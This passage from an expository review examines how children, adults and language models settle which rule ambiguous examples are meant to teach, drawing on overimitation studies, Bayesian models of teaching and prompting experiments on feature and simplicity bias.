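Chimpanzees copied the useless step when the box was opaque, but largely dropped it when the box was clear and they could see what the step did. Those that started with the clear box mostly kept ignoring the top hole when they moved to the opaque one. Children copied the step in every condition, even though the experimenter in the main study told them they could get the reward however they thought necessary and left the room. She did this because children in a pilot study had told her that the game was about copying.

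The comparison is not perfectly even, because both groups watched a human, so only the children were watching their own species. But *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reviews studies that found the same contrast. This copying, known as *overimitation*, appeared in children and adults from several cultures but not in other apes.

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to stop children from copying useless steps. They trained three- to five-year-olds to spot such steps, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised them for calling the steps silly. The children then watched an adult open unfamiliar, largely transparent puzzle objects with one useless step included. They performed that step far more often than children who opened the objects without watching the adult. Children who did best in the training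 copied as much as the rest.

The researchers then told each child that the experiment was over and asked the child to check quickly whether the toys were back inside. Copying did not fall significantly for two of the three objects. Nor did it fall significantly in a new group of children who heard beforehand that the adult might do something "silly and extra" and that they should leave it out. But when the useless step and the useful one took place on two unconnected objects, children performed the useless step no more often than children who had never seen the adult do it.

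Lyons and colleagues conclude that children automatically treat an adult's purposeful actions as causally necessary, unless that would require one object to affect another without contact. If children were copying just for fun or to be sociable, separating the objects should have made no difference. The test comparing connected and unconnected objects involved only 29 children, and the difference was only just significant.

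Mistaken beliefs about causes cannot fully explain why children copy unnecessary actions. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, the objects were familiar and easy to understand, yet 62% of children copied at least one unnecessary action, and older children copied more. Children who copied an action also rated it as more irrational than did children who left it out. They may have thought the task was supposed to be done that way, which is the normative explanation that Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) discuss alongside the causal one. Both explanations could be right, and causal mistakes may be more common when the child is young and the object is unfamiliar.

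On either view, it matters that the adult acted on purpose. Horner and Whiten contrast their result with that of an earlier study by Stephen Want and Paul Harris, in which the demonstrator said "Oops" after a useless action and three-year-olds tended to leave that action out.

### A model of teaching

The head-touching adult may have wanted only to turn on a lamp. A teacher wants the learner to find the right rule, which makes the choice of examples much more informative. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this situation with two equations. If *h* is a rule and *d* is a set of examples that are true of it, the teacher chooses examples according to

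$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto \big(P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)\big)^{\alpha}.$$

The teacher favors examples that would make the learner more confident of the right rule. The number α measures how strongly. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among the true examples, and as α grows the teacher increasingly picks only the best. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. The learner then applies Bayes' rule, using the teacher's choice as the likelihood:

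$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) = \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who chooses at random, work out what the learner would believe, work out what a teacher who knew this would choose, and repeat until the results stop changing. Shafto and colleagues do not claim that people go through these steps in their heads.

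Suppose a new word means either "dog" or "Dalmatian", and the learner finds the two equally likely. The teacher can point at either a Dalmatian or a poodle, but not both, and points at the Dalmatian. The teacher had to choose the Dalmatian if the word means "Dalmatian", but could have chosen either animal if it means "dog".

| Round | Chance that a teacher of "dog" points at the Dalmatian | Learner's probability that the word means "Dalmatian" |
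|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1/2 | 67% |
| 1 | 1/4 | 80% |
| 2 | 1/6 | 86% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 89% |
| Limit | 0 | 100% |

The second row is calculated from the learner's beliefs in the first. The learner gives "dog" a probability of 1/3 after seeing the Dalmatian and 1 after seeing the poodle. A teacher of "dog" who chooses examples in proportion to these probabilities points at the Dalmatian with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 1/4. The learner's probability for "Dalmatian" after seeing the Dalmatian then rises to 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%.

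The size principle already favors the narrower meaning in the first row. In the later rows, the learner also considers what else the teacher could have done. A teacher of "dog" would have pointed at the poodle. If there were no poodle, both teachers would have to point at the Dalmatian, and the learner would be back at 50%. The teacher's options matter here, just as Gergely and colleagues thought the adult's free hands mattered to infants.

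Shafto and colleagues tested the model in three experiments. In the first, students saw a rectangle and picked two points to help someone else guess where it was. The model predicts that they will pick points in opposite corners or just outside the edge. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points that students placed inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of those outside were close to its boundary. Other students guessed a rectangle from two points inside it. Those who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, while those who had picked the points themselves did not.

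In another experiment, students chose two switches to flip to show how three things caused one another. The model's predictions correlated with their choices at 0.94 to 0.97 for the three causal patterns. Each correlation covers only six possible pairs of switches, so it is weaker evidence than its size suggests, although the researchers had not adjusted α to fit.

The model describes teachers better than it describes learners. When one point was inside the rectangle and one outside, learners who had not taught first went against its prediction. With the switches, learners showed all four predicted effects if they had taught first, but only two if they had not. Shafto and colleagues suggest that it is demanding to reason about a teacher who is reasoning about a learner, and that having taught lets people remember which examples they would have chosen. The experimenters also told all participants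 what sort of rule to expect, whereas someone reading an ambiguous prompt has to guess.

### What a teacher leaves out

If a helpful teacher shows everything that matters, whatever the teacher leaves out probably doesn't matter. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, tested whether preschoolers draw this conclusion. They built a plastic-pipe toy that could squeak, light up and play notes, and had a hidden mirror. An adult told some children, "I'm going to show you how my toy works", and made it squeak. For others, the adult gave the same lesson but then broke off to do something else, or seemed to discover the squeak by accident, or demonstrated nothing. All 85 children then played with the toy alone.

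| What the child saw | Other functions found, out of three | Kinds of action tried |
|---|---|---|
| Complete lesson | 0.72 | 4.0 |
| Interrupted lesson | 1.30 | 5.3 |
| Accidental discovery | 1.20 | 5.9 |
| No demonstration | 1.15 | 6.2 |

The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison because the child heard the same words and saw the same squeak. The only difference was that the adult might have had more to show.

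A second experiment, with 64 children, varied who received the lesson. On average, children found 0.50 other functions after a lesson of their own, 0.75 after overhearing a lesson given to another child, and 1.31 after overhearing one given to a parent. They found 1.00 after watching an adult make the toy squeak for her own amusement. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that children learn more from what a teacher leaves out of another child's lesson, because that child probably knows about as much as they do, whereas a teacher might leave things out for an adult. Children learned about the squeak equally well in both cases, which suggests that they weren't just paying less attention to a lesson for their parent.

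The children were wrong about the toy because the experimenter had deliberately held back three functions. If a teacher who knew the toy had shown them everything it did, the same inference would have saved them a pointless search for more. The inference misleads learners whose teachers are ignorant, hurried or careless about what they leave out.

### Where beliefs about the teacher come from

The remaining experiment by Shafto and colleagues varied how the examples were chosen separately from what participants were told about the choice. Participants saw three lines of different lengths and judged which other lines belonged to the same category. Some sets came from people whom the researchers had asked to teach the category, and others were random. For each kind of set, the researchers told some participants that a teacher had chosen the lines and others that the lines were a random sample.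 Participants who believed a teacher had chosen the lines generalized less widely, whichever kind of set they saw. That belief came from the instructions, because the three lines alone didn't show who had picked them.

Assuming that the writer is a helpful teacher doesn't tell a reader which rule the film and restaurant prompt is meant to teach. Suppose the writer can label any of the four kinds of review and wants to teach sentiment to a reader who is undecided between sentiment and topic. With α at 1, the model's teacher would choose a conflict item two thirds of the time for a single example. A teacher of topic would do the same, so a prompt with no conflict items is equally unlikely under both rules and doesn't change the odds between them. The reader might instead conclude that the writer never thought of the other rule, or labeled whatever reviews were at hand.

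Shafto and colleagues suggest that a learner could estimate α from the examples a teacher gives. The learner would still need a prior over how helpful teachers are, and some idea of which rival rules this particular teacher was trying to exclude.

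## Prompting experiments with two equally predictive features

In January 2023, Si and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3 on the film and restaurant prompt and more than twenty others built the same way. The davinci version had been trained only to predict text, while text-davinci-002 had also gone through instruction tuning, which is further training that makes a model better at carrying out requests. Both are now several generations out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The experiment still matters because it compares many features with a single method, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of it on models from 2025 or 2026.

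### What the two GPT-3 models went by

Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, eight labeled 1 and eight labeled 0, and no instruction. The models then labeled 1,200 conflict items. Si and colleagues did this with three random sets of demonstrations and averaged the results.

The texts came from existing datasets for four tasks. Each dataset's usual feature is the one that researchers normally ask models to predict. Si and colleagues paired it with several other features, one at a time. The last two columns show how often a model's answers matched the usual feature, so 50% means no overall preference.

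| Task | Usual feature | Rival features | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Whether a review is positive | Topic, length, final punctuation, a particular word, words in capitals | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Toxicity | Whether a comment is toxic | The group it mentions, length, words in capitals | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| Inference | Whether one sentence implies another | Genre, length, negation, word overlap | 31.9% | 66.1% |
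| Question answering | Whether the answer is yes | Question word, form of the question, word overlap, length of the passage | 38.2% | 73.4% |

On average, both models strongly favored sentiment over length, punctuation, capitals and single words such as "food". But on the film and restaurant prompt, the base model followed sentiment on only 56% of the conflict items, while the tuned model followed it on 92%.

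On inference and question answering, the base model tended to follow the rival features, while the tuned model tended to follow the usual one. The base model was especially likely to follow genre, which was whether the sentences came from government documents or from fiction or telephone calls. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed the tuned model to similar tasks.

A low score can also reflect lack of skill. The base model may have followed genre because it could not tell whether one sentence implies another. When Si and colleagues replaced half the demonstrations with conflict items labeled by implication, the base model still followed implication on only 53% of the test items, compared with 78% for the tuned model. So the two models' opposite preferences on inference may come partly from a difference in ability. A difference in ability is a less likely explanation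 for question answering, where the base model's score rose from 38% to 69% when the labels were "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0.

The scores near 46% on toxicity could come from a model with no preference between the two features or from one that used neither. No form of steering raised either model's average on toxicity above 61%, whereas the tuned model followed the rival features on 86.5% of items when the demonstrations came with explanations. The tuned model probably recognized the rival features well enough but had trouble with what the dataset counts as toxic. The base model also favored length and capitals, following them on about two thirds of the items, which doesn't show in the average.

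### Steering the choice

A user who wants the other feature can change the prompt. Si and colleagues compared four ways of doing so:

- *Label words* replace 1 and 0 with words that hint at the feature, such as "government" and "fiction".
- An *instruction* at the top of the prompt describes the rule.
- *Explanations* after each demonstration state the reason for its label, for instance that the review ends with an exclamation mark.
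- *Conflict examples*, labeled by the intended feature, replace half of the demonstrations.

The next table gives the tuned model's results on MultiNLI, the inference dataset, when the intended feature was one of the rivals. The first column of figures shows how often the model followed the rival without steering, and the others show the change with steering, in percentage points.

| Intended feature | No steering | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Conflict examples |
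|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre (government or fiction) | 28.7% | +66.8 | +42.0 | +47.7 | +37.3 |
| Genre (government or telephone) | 39.5% | +58.2 | +41.3 | +51.8 | +45.9 |
| Length | 27.3% | −4.5 | +6.8 | +26.5 | +12.8 |
| Negation | 34.7% | −0.9 | +28.7 | +9.1 | +0.7 |
| Word overlap | 39.2% | −3.2 | −3.8 | +3.1 | +12.7 |

Label words raised the use of genre from 28.7% to 95.5%, a larger increase than eight conflict examples produced. They slightly reduced the use of word overlap, which here means that every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Si and colleagues think that models find overlap hard to recognize. The label words may also have been worse hints for overlap than for genre. "Government" and "fiction" describe the texts, but for overlap the prompt only added the question "Overlap?" and the answers "yes" and "no". After a pair of sentences, those answers could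 as easily be about whether the first implies the second.

Conflict examples worked for one feature but barely for another, although they should be the most reliable of the four methods because only they make the wrong rule contradict the demonstrations. When the tuned model had to label reviews by topic instead of sentiment, they raised its use of topic from 8% to 99%. When the intended feature was the final punctuation mark, they raised the model's use of punctuation from 0.9% to only 2.0%. Sentiment then matched the labels of only eight of the 16 demonstrations, no better than chance, but the model kept labeling by sentiment.

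A Bayesian learner that allowed for no labeling errors would have dropped the sentiment rule at the first example where it conflicted with the label. One that allowed for some errors could have kept it longer if it had assigned the punctuation rule a very low prior probability. Si and colleagues offer a related explanation, that in-context learning may work partly by recognizing a task the model already knows rather than learning the link between inputs and labels from scratch. Sorting reviews by sentiment is a far more common task than sorting them by exclamation mark. The model followed punctuation more often when every demonstration spelled out the punctuation rule, but still only half the time.

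Averaged over all the rivals, an instruction raised the tuned model's use of the intended feature by 24 points and lowered the base model's by two. Conflict examples helped the base model more, by 19 points, and moved it further from sentiment to punctuation (from 2% to 27%) than they moved the tuned model. Instruction tuning seems to have made GPT-3 easier to steer by describing the task, though in this case harder to steer with conflict examples.

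### People and an ideal learner on the same prompts

AmbiBench, the benchmark that Tamkin and colleagues built, allows a comparison with people. Its sentences come from templates, such as "The hawk is in the canyon", and each has two features from one of three pairs:

- a human or animal subject, and an indoor or outdoor location;
- the pronoun "he" or "she", and a religious or secular leader;
- a proper or common noun, and the presence or absence of a negation.

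In the first experiment, a person or model saw two sentences labeled X and Y that fit both features, then labeled a conflict item. The instruction either named the intended feature or replaced its name with "[category withheld]". Each model answered 720 prompts of each kind, and each person answered one prompt.

Tamkin and colleagues chose the intended feature at random, so a learner should be right about half the time when the instructions don't name it. People and many of the models scored about that. But people were right every time the intended feature was negation, and Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people have an inductive bias toward negation that models lack. Anyone who always went by negation would be wrong whenever the intended feature was the noun, so the perfect score reflects a preference rather than skill. The score also rests on few answers, since the whole experiment had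 84 participants, or about seven for each combination of feature and instruction.

When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Two instruction-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003, came close. The other models did much worse, including the base version of GPT-3.

The second experiment withheld the name but gave up to 20 examples. The learner guessed each label and then saw the right answer. Here the two features varied independently, so the examples soon settled which one mattered. The probability that the first *k* examples still fit both features is

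$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k-1},$$

which is a half after two examples and less than 1% after eight. Tamkin and colleagues compared people and models with an ideal Bayesian learner that guesses until the examples settle the feature and makes no mistakes afterward.

The best model, text-davinci-002, was significantly more accurate than the 96 human participants. People did about as well as curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a large model from AI21. The participants and all of these models were much less accurate than the ideal learner. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the result superhuman, because online participants can get tired or distracted over 20 examples. The experiment also doesn't measure feature bias, because a learner with a strong bias could still do well by abandoning the wrong feature as soon as an example contradicted it.

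Tamkin and colleagues then tried to teach the base model this skill by fine-tuning it on 272 prompts from four of the six tasks. In these prompts, two features varied and the examples gradually showed which one counted. On the two remaining tasks, the fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002 overall and did better than it over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement, so practice with the format cannot explain the gain. The two remaining tasks also used the same kind of template as the training tasks, so it is unclear how far the skill would carry over to ordinary prompts.

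The last test used an ordinary request. The prompt gave text-davinci-002 two commands that create online storage for people with Japanese names, both placing the storage in Japan, followed by a request for a command for someone with an American, Greek or Indian name. The examples fit both "always use the Japanese data center" and "use a data center that suits the name". The model chose another region much more often for American names than for Greek or Indian ones. Adding one example with a name of the same origin, showing that the name should not affect the region, almost eliminated the errors. But a user would have to notice the problem first, and the region is a short item in what may be a long command.

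### Shape or color, image or text

The way a prompt presents its examples can also change which feature a model uses. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, gave three models that accept both text and images (Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and a version of Claude) the same objects as photographs or as descriptions. The objects were ten solid shapes, such as cubes and cones, in four colors. The models did three tasks, each adapted from research on people:

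- *One category.* Three objects of the same shape and color share a made-up name. Does the name also apply to an object that matches only in shape, or only in color?
- *Two categories.* A green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep". What is a yellow cube?
- *Odd one out.* Most of the objects are alike, but one differs in shape and another in color. Which is the odd one out?

Allen and colleagues subtracted the share of answers based on color from the share based on shape. Overall, the models leaned toward shape, as people do, but only moderately. In the two tasks with named categories, all three models leaned more toward shape when they saw photographs than when they read descriptions. Gemini did the same in the odd-one-out task, but Claude and GPT-4o leaned more toward shape with descriptions. This reversal was statistically significant only for Claude.

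The models also leaned toward whichever feature was mentioned first. Allen and colleagues found this by comparing descriptions such as "an object that has color red and shape cube" with versions that gave the shape before the color. Word order could account for part of the difference between images and text, because the main comparison used ordinary English phrases such as "a red cube", in which color comes first.

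Allen and colleagues suggest a pragmatic explanation, based on what speakers normally intend by their choice of words. A photograph shows an object's color whether or not color matters, whereas a writer usually mentions only what is relevant, and sometimes puts the most useful adjective first. A model trained on human writing may therefore treat the feature mentioned first as the important one. This would resemble the inference made by Shafto's learners, who drew stronger conclusions from examples when they believed that a teacher had chosen them. The pragmatic explanation accounts fairly well for the effect of word order, but it does not explain why two of the models reversed the usual pattern in the odd-one-out task.

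Some results have no obvious explanation. With three objects in the odd-one-out task, Gemini favored shape more than it did with four to six, and the difference between photographs and descriptions reversed. When Allen and colleagues gave Gemini a single named object, or three that varied in color or shape, its answers were noisy and showed only a hint of the human tendency to ignore a feature that varies among the examples. A measured shape bias therefore depends partly on the task and the wording, so one test is not enough to establish that a model has one.

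### What newer experiments add

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alongside 30 people. The researchers gave made-up names to pictures of 90 objects, some familiar and some invented, then altered each picture in up to 20 steps. One series removed parts, for example, and another changed the texture. People and models rated from 1 to 7 whether the altered object could have the same name as the original.

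Removing parts, adding parts and bending the shape lowered both people's and models' ratings most, while changing the color barely affected most models' ratings. But the models rated the names much higher than people did. After ten steps of removing parts or bending the shape, people's average rating was below 3, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. Part of the reason may be a tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects, it gave a 6 in 30% of cases.

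This experiment differs from Allen and colleagues' because each series altered one property and never set shape against color. It does indicate that somewhat newer models are still sensitive to shape, including with unfamiliar objects. It also shows that a model can rank the changes in much the same order as people do and still extend a category much further than they do, which a score for shape over color would not measure.

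Newer experiments on text mostly test what happens when a few examples settle the rule. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) tested Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, on turning verbs into the past tense. Some verbs, such as "cut", do not change, so they also fit the rule "copy the word". Even when seven of the ten examples were ambiguous, the model was 95% accurate. Three clear examples were enough here, whereas eight could not get text-davinci-002 to label reviews by punctuation. The past tense is a familiar task, though, and copying may compete with it less strongly than sentiment competes with punctuation.

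*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* examined competing rules inside Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta. It identified attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between words, whose output resembles a description of the task. In one test, the intended task was to name a product's maker, but examples such as "Hwasong-6: North Korea" also fit naming its country. These examples weakened the activity associated with makers and triggered activity associated with countries. Strengthening the heads for an intended task fixed some prompts that had failed. Both rules can therefore affect activity inside the model even when its answer follows only one.

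These results don't show whether a current model would still label by sentiment after eight examples that contradict that rule. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, so they could list the rules that fit and check each one against the demonstrations. They might also recognize prompts like these as ones that psychologists and researchers use. Si and colleagues' design, with the same features and bare digits as labels, would be cheap to rerun on current models.

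### Do models notice that a prompt is ambiguous?

Allen and colleagues found that when descriptions listed the color and shape of three objects with the same name, Claude and GPT-4o did not extend the name to an object that matched in only color or only shape. This is weak evidence that the models noticed any ambiguity. The prompt asked for a yes or no and encouraged a best guess, so the models had no simple way to answer that it was unclear. Answering no to both objects is also correct if the name belongs only to objects with that color and that shape, and a learner that follows the size principle would favor this narrower rule.

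Models cannot always name the rule they are using. After 20 AmbiBench examples, Tamkin and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to name the withheld category. The models labeled the sentences well, but they only sometimes named the category correctly for religious leaders and proper nouns, and they struggled with the other features. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave models many ambiguous examples and one that settled the rule, and asked them to name the example that mattered most. Larger models did this better. Ye and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on these tasks to make sure they used the decisive example, but report that their overall conclusions were the same before the fine-tuning.

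*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models can often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge whether it is ambiguous, but rarely ask for clarification when asked to answer it. Adding retrieved documents to the prompt made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The paper tested questions with several possible meanings, such as those containing a name that several people share, rather than sets of demonstrations. If models behave the same way with demonstrations, a model that doesn't ask which rule to follow may still have considered more than one.

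In longer tasks, a model that doesn't ask what the user wants may do the wrong thing. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) turned clearly specified tasks in shopping, coding and professional work into vague requests, so the model had to learn what a simulated user wanted through conversation. (A POMDP is a standard mathematical model of decisions with incomplete information.) The models recovered the intended task only 22% to 32% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the same setting. They often acted too early or asked unhelpful questions. Further training improved the models, but they still did worse than people.

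Instead of asking the user which rule applies, a model can give several answers, each with the interpretation behind it, as *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes. For the positive restaurant review, it would say that the label is 1 if the labels record sentiment and 0 if they record topic. This saves the user a round of conversation, but it becomes unwieldy when many rules fit.

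### Asking for the example that separates the rules

If a model does ask, some questions are much more useful than others. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, measure a question by how evenly its possible answers divide the candidate solutions. If the candidates are equally probable and a share *p*ₐ of them would give the answer *a*, the expected gain in information, in bits, is

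$$-\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a.$$

Four rules that use only sentiment and topic fit the film and restaurant prompt: "1 if positive", "1 if about a film", "1 only if both", and "1 if either". All four label a positive film review 1, so another such label adds no information. Two of them label a positive restaurant review 1 and two label it 0, so learning its label gives one bit of information. A negative film review also splits the rules evenly, but into different pairs, so the two labels together identify the rule.

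Kobalczyk and colleagues had models apply this measure explicitly. The model first writes a sample of possible solutions and several questions. It then works out what the answer to each question would be if each solution were correct, and asks the question that divides the sample most evenly. In a Twenty Questions game about animals, GPT-3.5 Turbo found the right animal sooner this way than when it asked whatever question seemed best. The advantage was much smaller for GPT-4o mini, a more capable model.

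The method did worse when it weighted the animals by the probabilities that the model assigned to them. Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that those probabilities are a biased guide to what the other player has in mind. The same problem could keep a model from asking about an ambiguous prompt. If it gives sentiment a probability of 97% and topic 3%, a question that separates the two would yield only about 0.19 bits of information by its own estimate, so the model will probably not ask it. A user who wanted topic would need that question most. Treating the candidates as equally probable avoids this, but it can lead the model to ask about rules that hardly anyone would intend.

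In a second experiment, the questions were requests for examples. The models wrote programs from short, possibly ambiguous descriptions. They proposed test inputs, ran their candidate programs on each one, and requested the correct output for the input where the candidates disagreed most. After four requests, more of their programs passed hidden tests than when they chose inputs without comparing candidates. The correct outputs came from a reference program, so the experiment does not show how well people would answer. The method also leaves open how a model should detect that a task is ambiguous and when it should stop requesting examples.

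Two robotics studies try to detect what demonstrations leave ambiguous. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) asks the user about features that vary a lot between demonstrations, assuming the demonstrator was not paying attention to them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same information to choose which behaviors to have the user compare. In simulations and a user study, its robot learned what people wanted faster than one using a standard method. But measuring variation would not reveal the ambiguity in the film and restaurant prompt. Sentiment and topic are both constant among the reviews labeled 1, so both would look deliberate.

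## Prompting experiments on simple and complex rules

The sentiment and topic rules each use only one feature, so the film and restaurant prompt can't show whether a model prefers simpler rules. Testing for that preference requires two rules of unequal complexity that fit the same examples, and a measure of simplicity. As "grue" and the "matching" reviews showed, that measure depends on the language used to state the rules.

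### Networks trained on a simple and a complex family

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this difficulty in *In-Context Occam's Razor* by controlling what their transformers learned. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in random sequences. In about half of the sequences, each symbol depended only on the one before it (order 1). In the rest, it depended on the previous three (order 3). Every order-1 sequence also fits an order-3 rule in which the two earlier symbols make no difference.

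The two families predict differently. If a sequence ends in *abc*, an order-1 predictor counts what has followed every *c*, while an order-3 predictor counts only what has followed *abc*. On new sequences of 300 symbols, the trained networks' predictions were close to the order-1 predictor's when the sequence was order 1, and to the order-3 predictor's when it was order 3. The networks did not default to the order-3 family, although it can describe both kinds of sequence.

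Deora and colleagues explain this with the Bayesian Occam effect. For a long sequence of *T* symbols from an alphabet of *V*, the log probability of the sequence under order *s* is approximately

$$\text{fit}_s - \frac{V^{s}(V-1)}{2}\,\log T.$$

With three symbols and a length of 300, the penalty is about 17 for order 1 and 154 for order 3. The order-3 family would have to fit better by 137 to offset this, and chance patterns in an order-1 sequence would improve its fit by far less. In a true order-3 sequence, the order-3 family's advantage in fit grows in proportion to *T*, while the penalty grows only with log *T*, so that family scores better overall once the sequence is long enough.

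Another experiment included prompts that both families fit exactly. The examples were lists of ten numbers, each paired with a weighted sum of the list. In the simple family, the last five weights were zero. With five to nine examples, one solution uses five weights and another uses ten, and the two usually give different sums for a new list. The network's predictions were much closer to those of the five-weight solution.

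Networks trained only on order-3 sequences did not switch to order-1 counts when they saw an order-1 sequence. The preference therefore came from having a simple family in the training data, not just from the transformer's design. The training also gave the two families equal weight, the assumption that produces the Occam effect. Ordinary text doesn't come sorted into a simple and a complex family, so these experiments can't be used to predict which rules a language model will treat as simple.

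### GPT-4 on strings of bits

Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with labeled strings of five to seven bits. The label was the first bit under the simple rule and the majority value of three bits under the complex rule. The table shows an example in which those three bits are the second, fourth and fifth.

| String | First bit | Majority | Use in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11010 | 1 | 1 | Example |
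| 00110 | 0 | 0 | Example |
| 01011 | 0 | 1 | Test |

The researchers gave 50 prompts to GPT-4, with examples on which the rules agreed. GPT-4's answers to test strings mostly followed the first bit, and the researchers concluded that it applies Occam's razor in this setting.

But the simple rule was always about the first position, so a bias toward position would give the same result. A model also favored the first position in the experiment with pairs such as [2, 5] → 2, where the two rules were about equally short.

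The control condition has a problem too. To check that GPT-4 could learn the majority rule, Deora and colleagues gave it examples in which the majority differed from the first bit, and its answers then agreed more with the majority. But if every example is of this kind, the correct answer is always the opposite of the first bit, including for the test string, so GPT-4 could have succeeded by flipping the first bit. The control shows that GPT-4 stopped copying the first bit when the examples contradicted that rule, but not that it could compute the majority. If it couldn't, its answers to the ambiguous prompts reflect a lack of ability as much as a preference.

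### Easier to learn is not the same as preferred

*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) extends Feldman's idea from people to language models. Each prompt introduces a made-up word, "bnik", through 20 examples. An example gives a quantity, such as Alice having 3 of 10 apples, and states whether she has bnik of the apples. The model then judges a new case. The researchers measured a concept's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest formula, so "less than 5" has a complexity of 1 and "between 5 and 10" has a complexity of 3.

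Accuracy fell in all four models as complexity rose from 1 to 5. It dropped from 90% to 74% in Qwen2-72B, the largest, and from 83% to 66% in Gemma 2 9B. The correlations between complexity and average accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96, but each is based on only five averages, and the one for Qwen2-72B narrowly missed statistical significance.

A preference for simple rules could produce this decline. Twenty examples of a complicated concept often also fit a simpler one, and a learner that chose the simpler one would get some new cases wrong. But a learner without this preference could show the same decline if it made more mistakes applying longer formulas. Wang and colleagues did not test which of two fitting rules a learner chooses, so their results, like Feldman's, mainly concern how easily a learner picks up a rule.

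The order of difficulty also depends on what a network has learned before. Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, compared two small transformers with the same design on Shepard's six types of rule. One had trained on realistic classification problems written by Claude 2, and the other on artificial problems that a weighted sum of the features could solve. The first roughly reproduced the human order of difficulty, in which Type II is easier than Type IV. For the second, Type II was as hard as Type VI, and Type IV was easier than Type III. This fits its training, because a weighted sum can express Type IV, which is a majority vote over three features, but not Type II.

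For numerical functions, smoothness plays a role similar to simplicity. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights up to 49 points from a random function and asked for the value at a new point. They then compared priors over functions by how probable each made the models' predictions. At every model size, the prior with the roughest functions made the predictions most probable. Jagadish and colleagues note that people, by contrast, strongly expect straight lines.

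The measure exaggerates roughness, however, because a prior for rough functions allows a wider range of values. When Akata and colleagues applied it to a statistical method that assumes smooth functions, that method's predictions also looked more probable under the rough prior. After a correction, smoother priors fit the models' predictions better in some cases, but priors for functions that change over short distances still fit best. Further training on smooth functions reduced the models' bias toward rough ones.

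### People and models on 112 logical rules

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared models with people on a much wider range of rules, using an experiment that Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman had published in 2016. Participants saw sets of up to five objects that varied in size, color and shape. For each set, they guessed which objects were "wudsy" and then saw the right answers. Each of the 112 rules had a list of 25 sets, or about 75 objects, and about 22 people worked through each list. The models received the objects as text, along with the right answers for all earlier sets.

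Thirty-four of the rules depended only on the object's own features, as in "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 also depended on the other objects in the set, as in "the only medium-sized object". The next table shows accuracy over the last quarter of the objects for people and for three of the ten models.

| Learner | Rules about the object alone | Rules that involve the rest of the set |
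|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.3% | 75.4% |
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |

All three models scored close to people, though they are old and Gemma 7B was small even when it came out. Loo and colleagues then had GPT-4 state its rule before labeling each set. They counted its final rule as equivalent to the true one if it accounted for every label. GPT-4's final rule met this standard for 44% of the rules about the object alone and for none of the others. Other researchers had fitted a Bayesian model with built-in logical operations to people's answers, and it scored 82% on the rules about the object alone and 23% on the others.

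GPT-4's rules were often long lists of features. When the true rule was "small and blue", it answered with small blue circles, rectangles or triangles, which is correct but longer than necessary. When the true rule was that an object has the same color as all other objects of its shape, GPT-4 proposed "blue or (triangle) or (green circle) or (yellow rectangle)", which accounted for only 58% of the labels. These answers don't show a preference for simplicity if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest formula. But GPT-4 hardly ever mentioned relations between objects, and a learner that considers only the features of single objects may have no shorter rule available.

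Loo and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether people find the short rule while GPT-4 builds a long one from pieces. Piantadosi and colleagues had asked participants to describe their rules, but the descriptions were too vague to analyze. People may also add pieces to a rule as new examples come in and not have a strong bias toward short rules.

### Intended and unintended rules in visual puzzles

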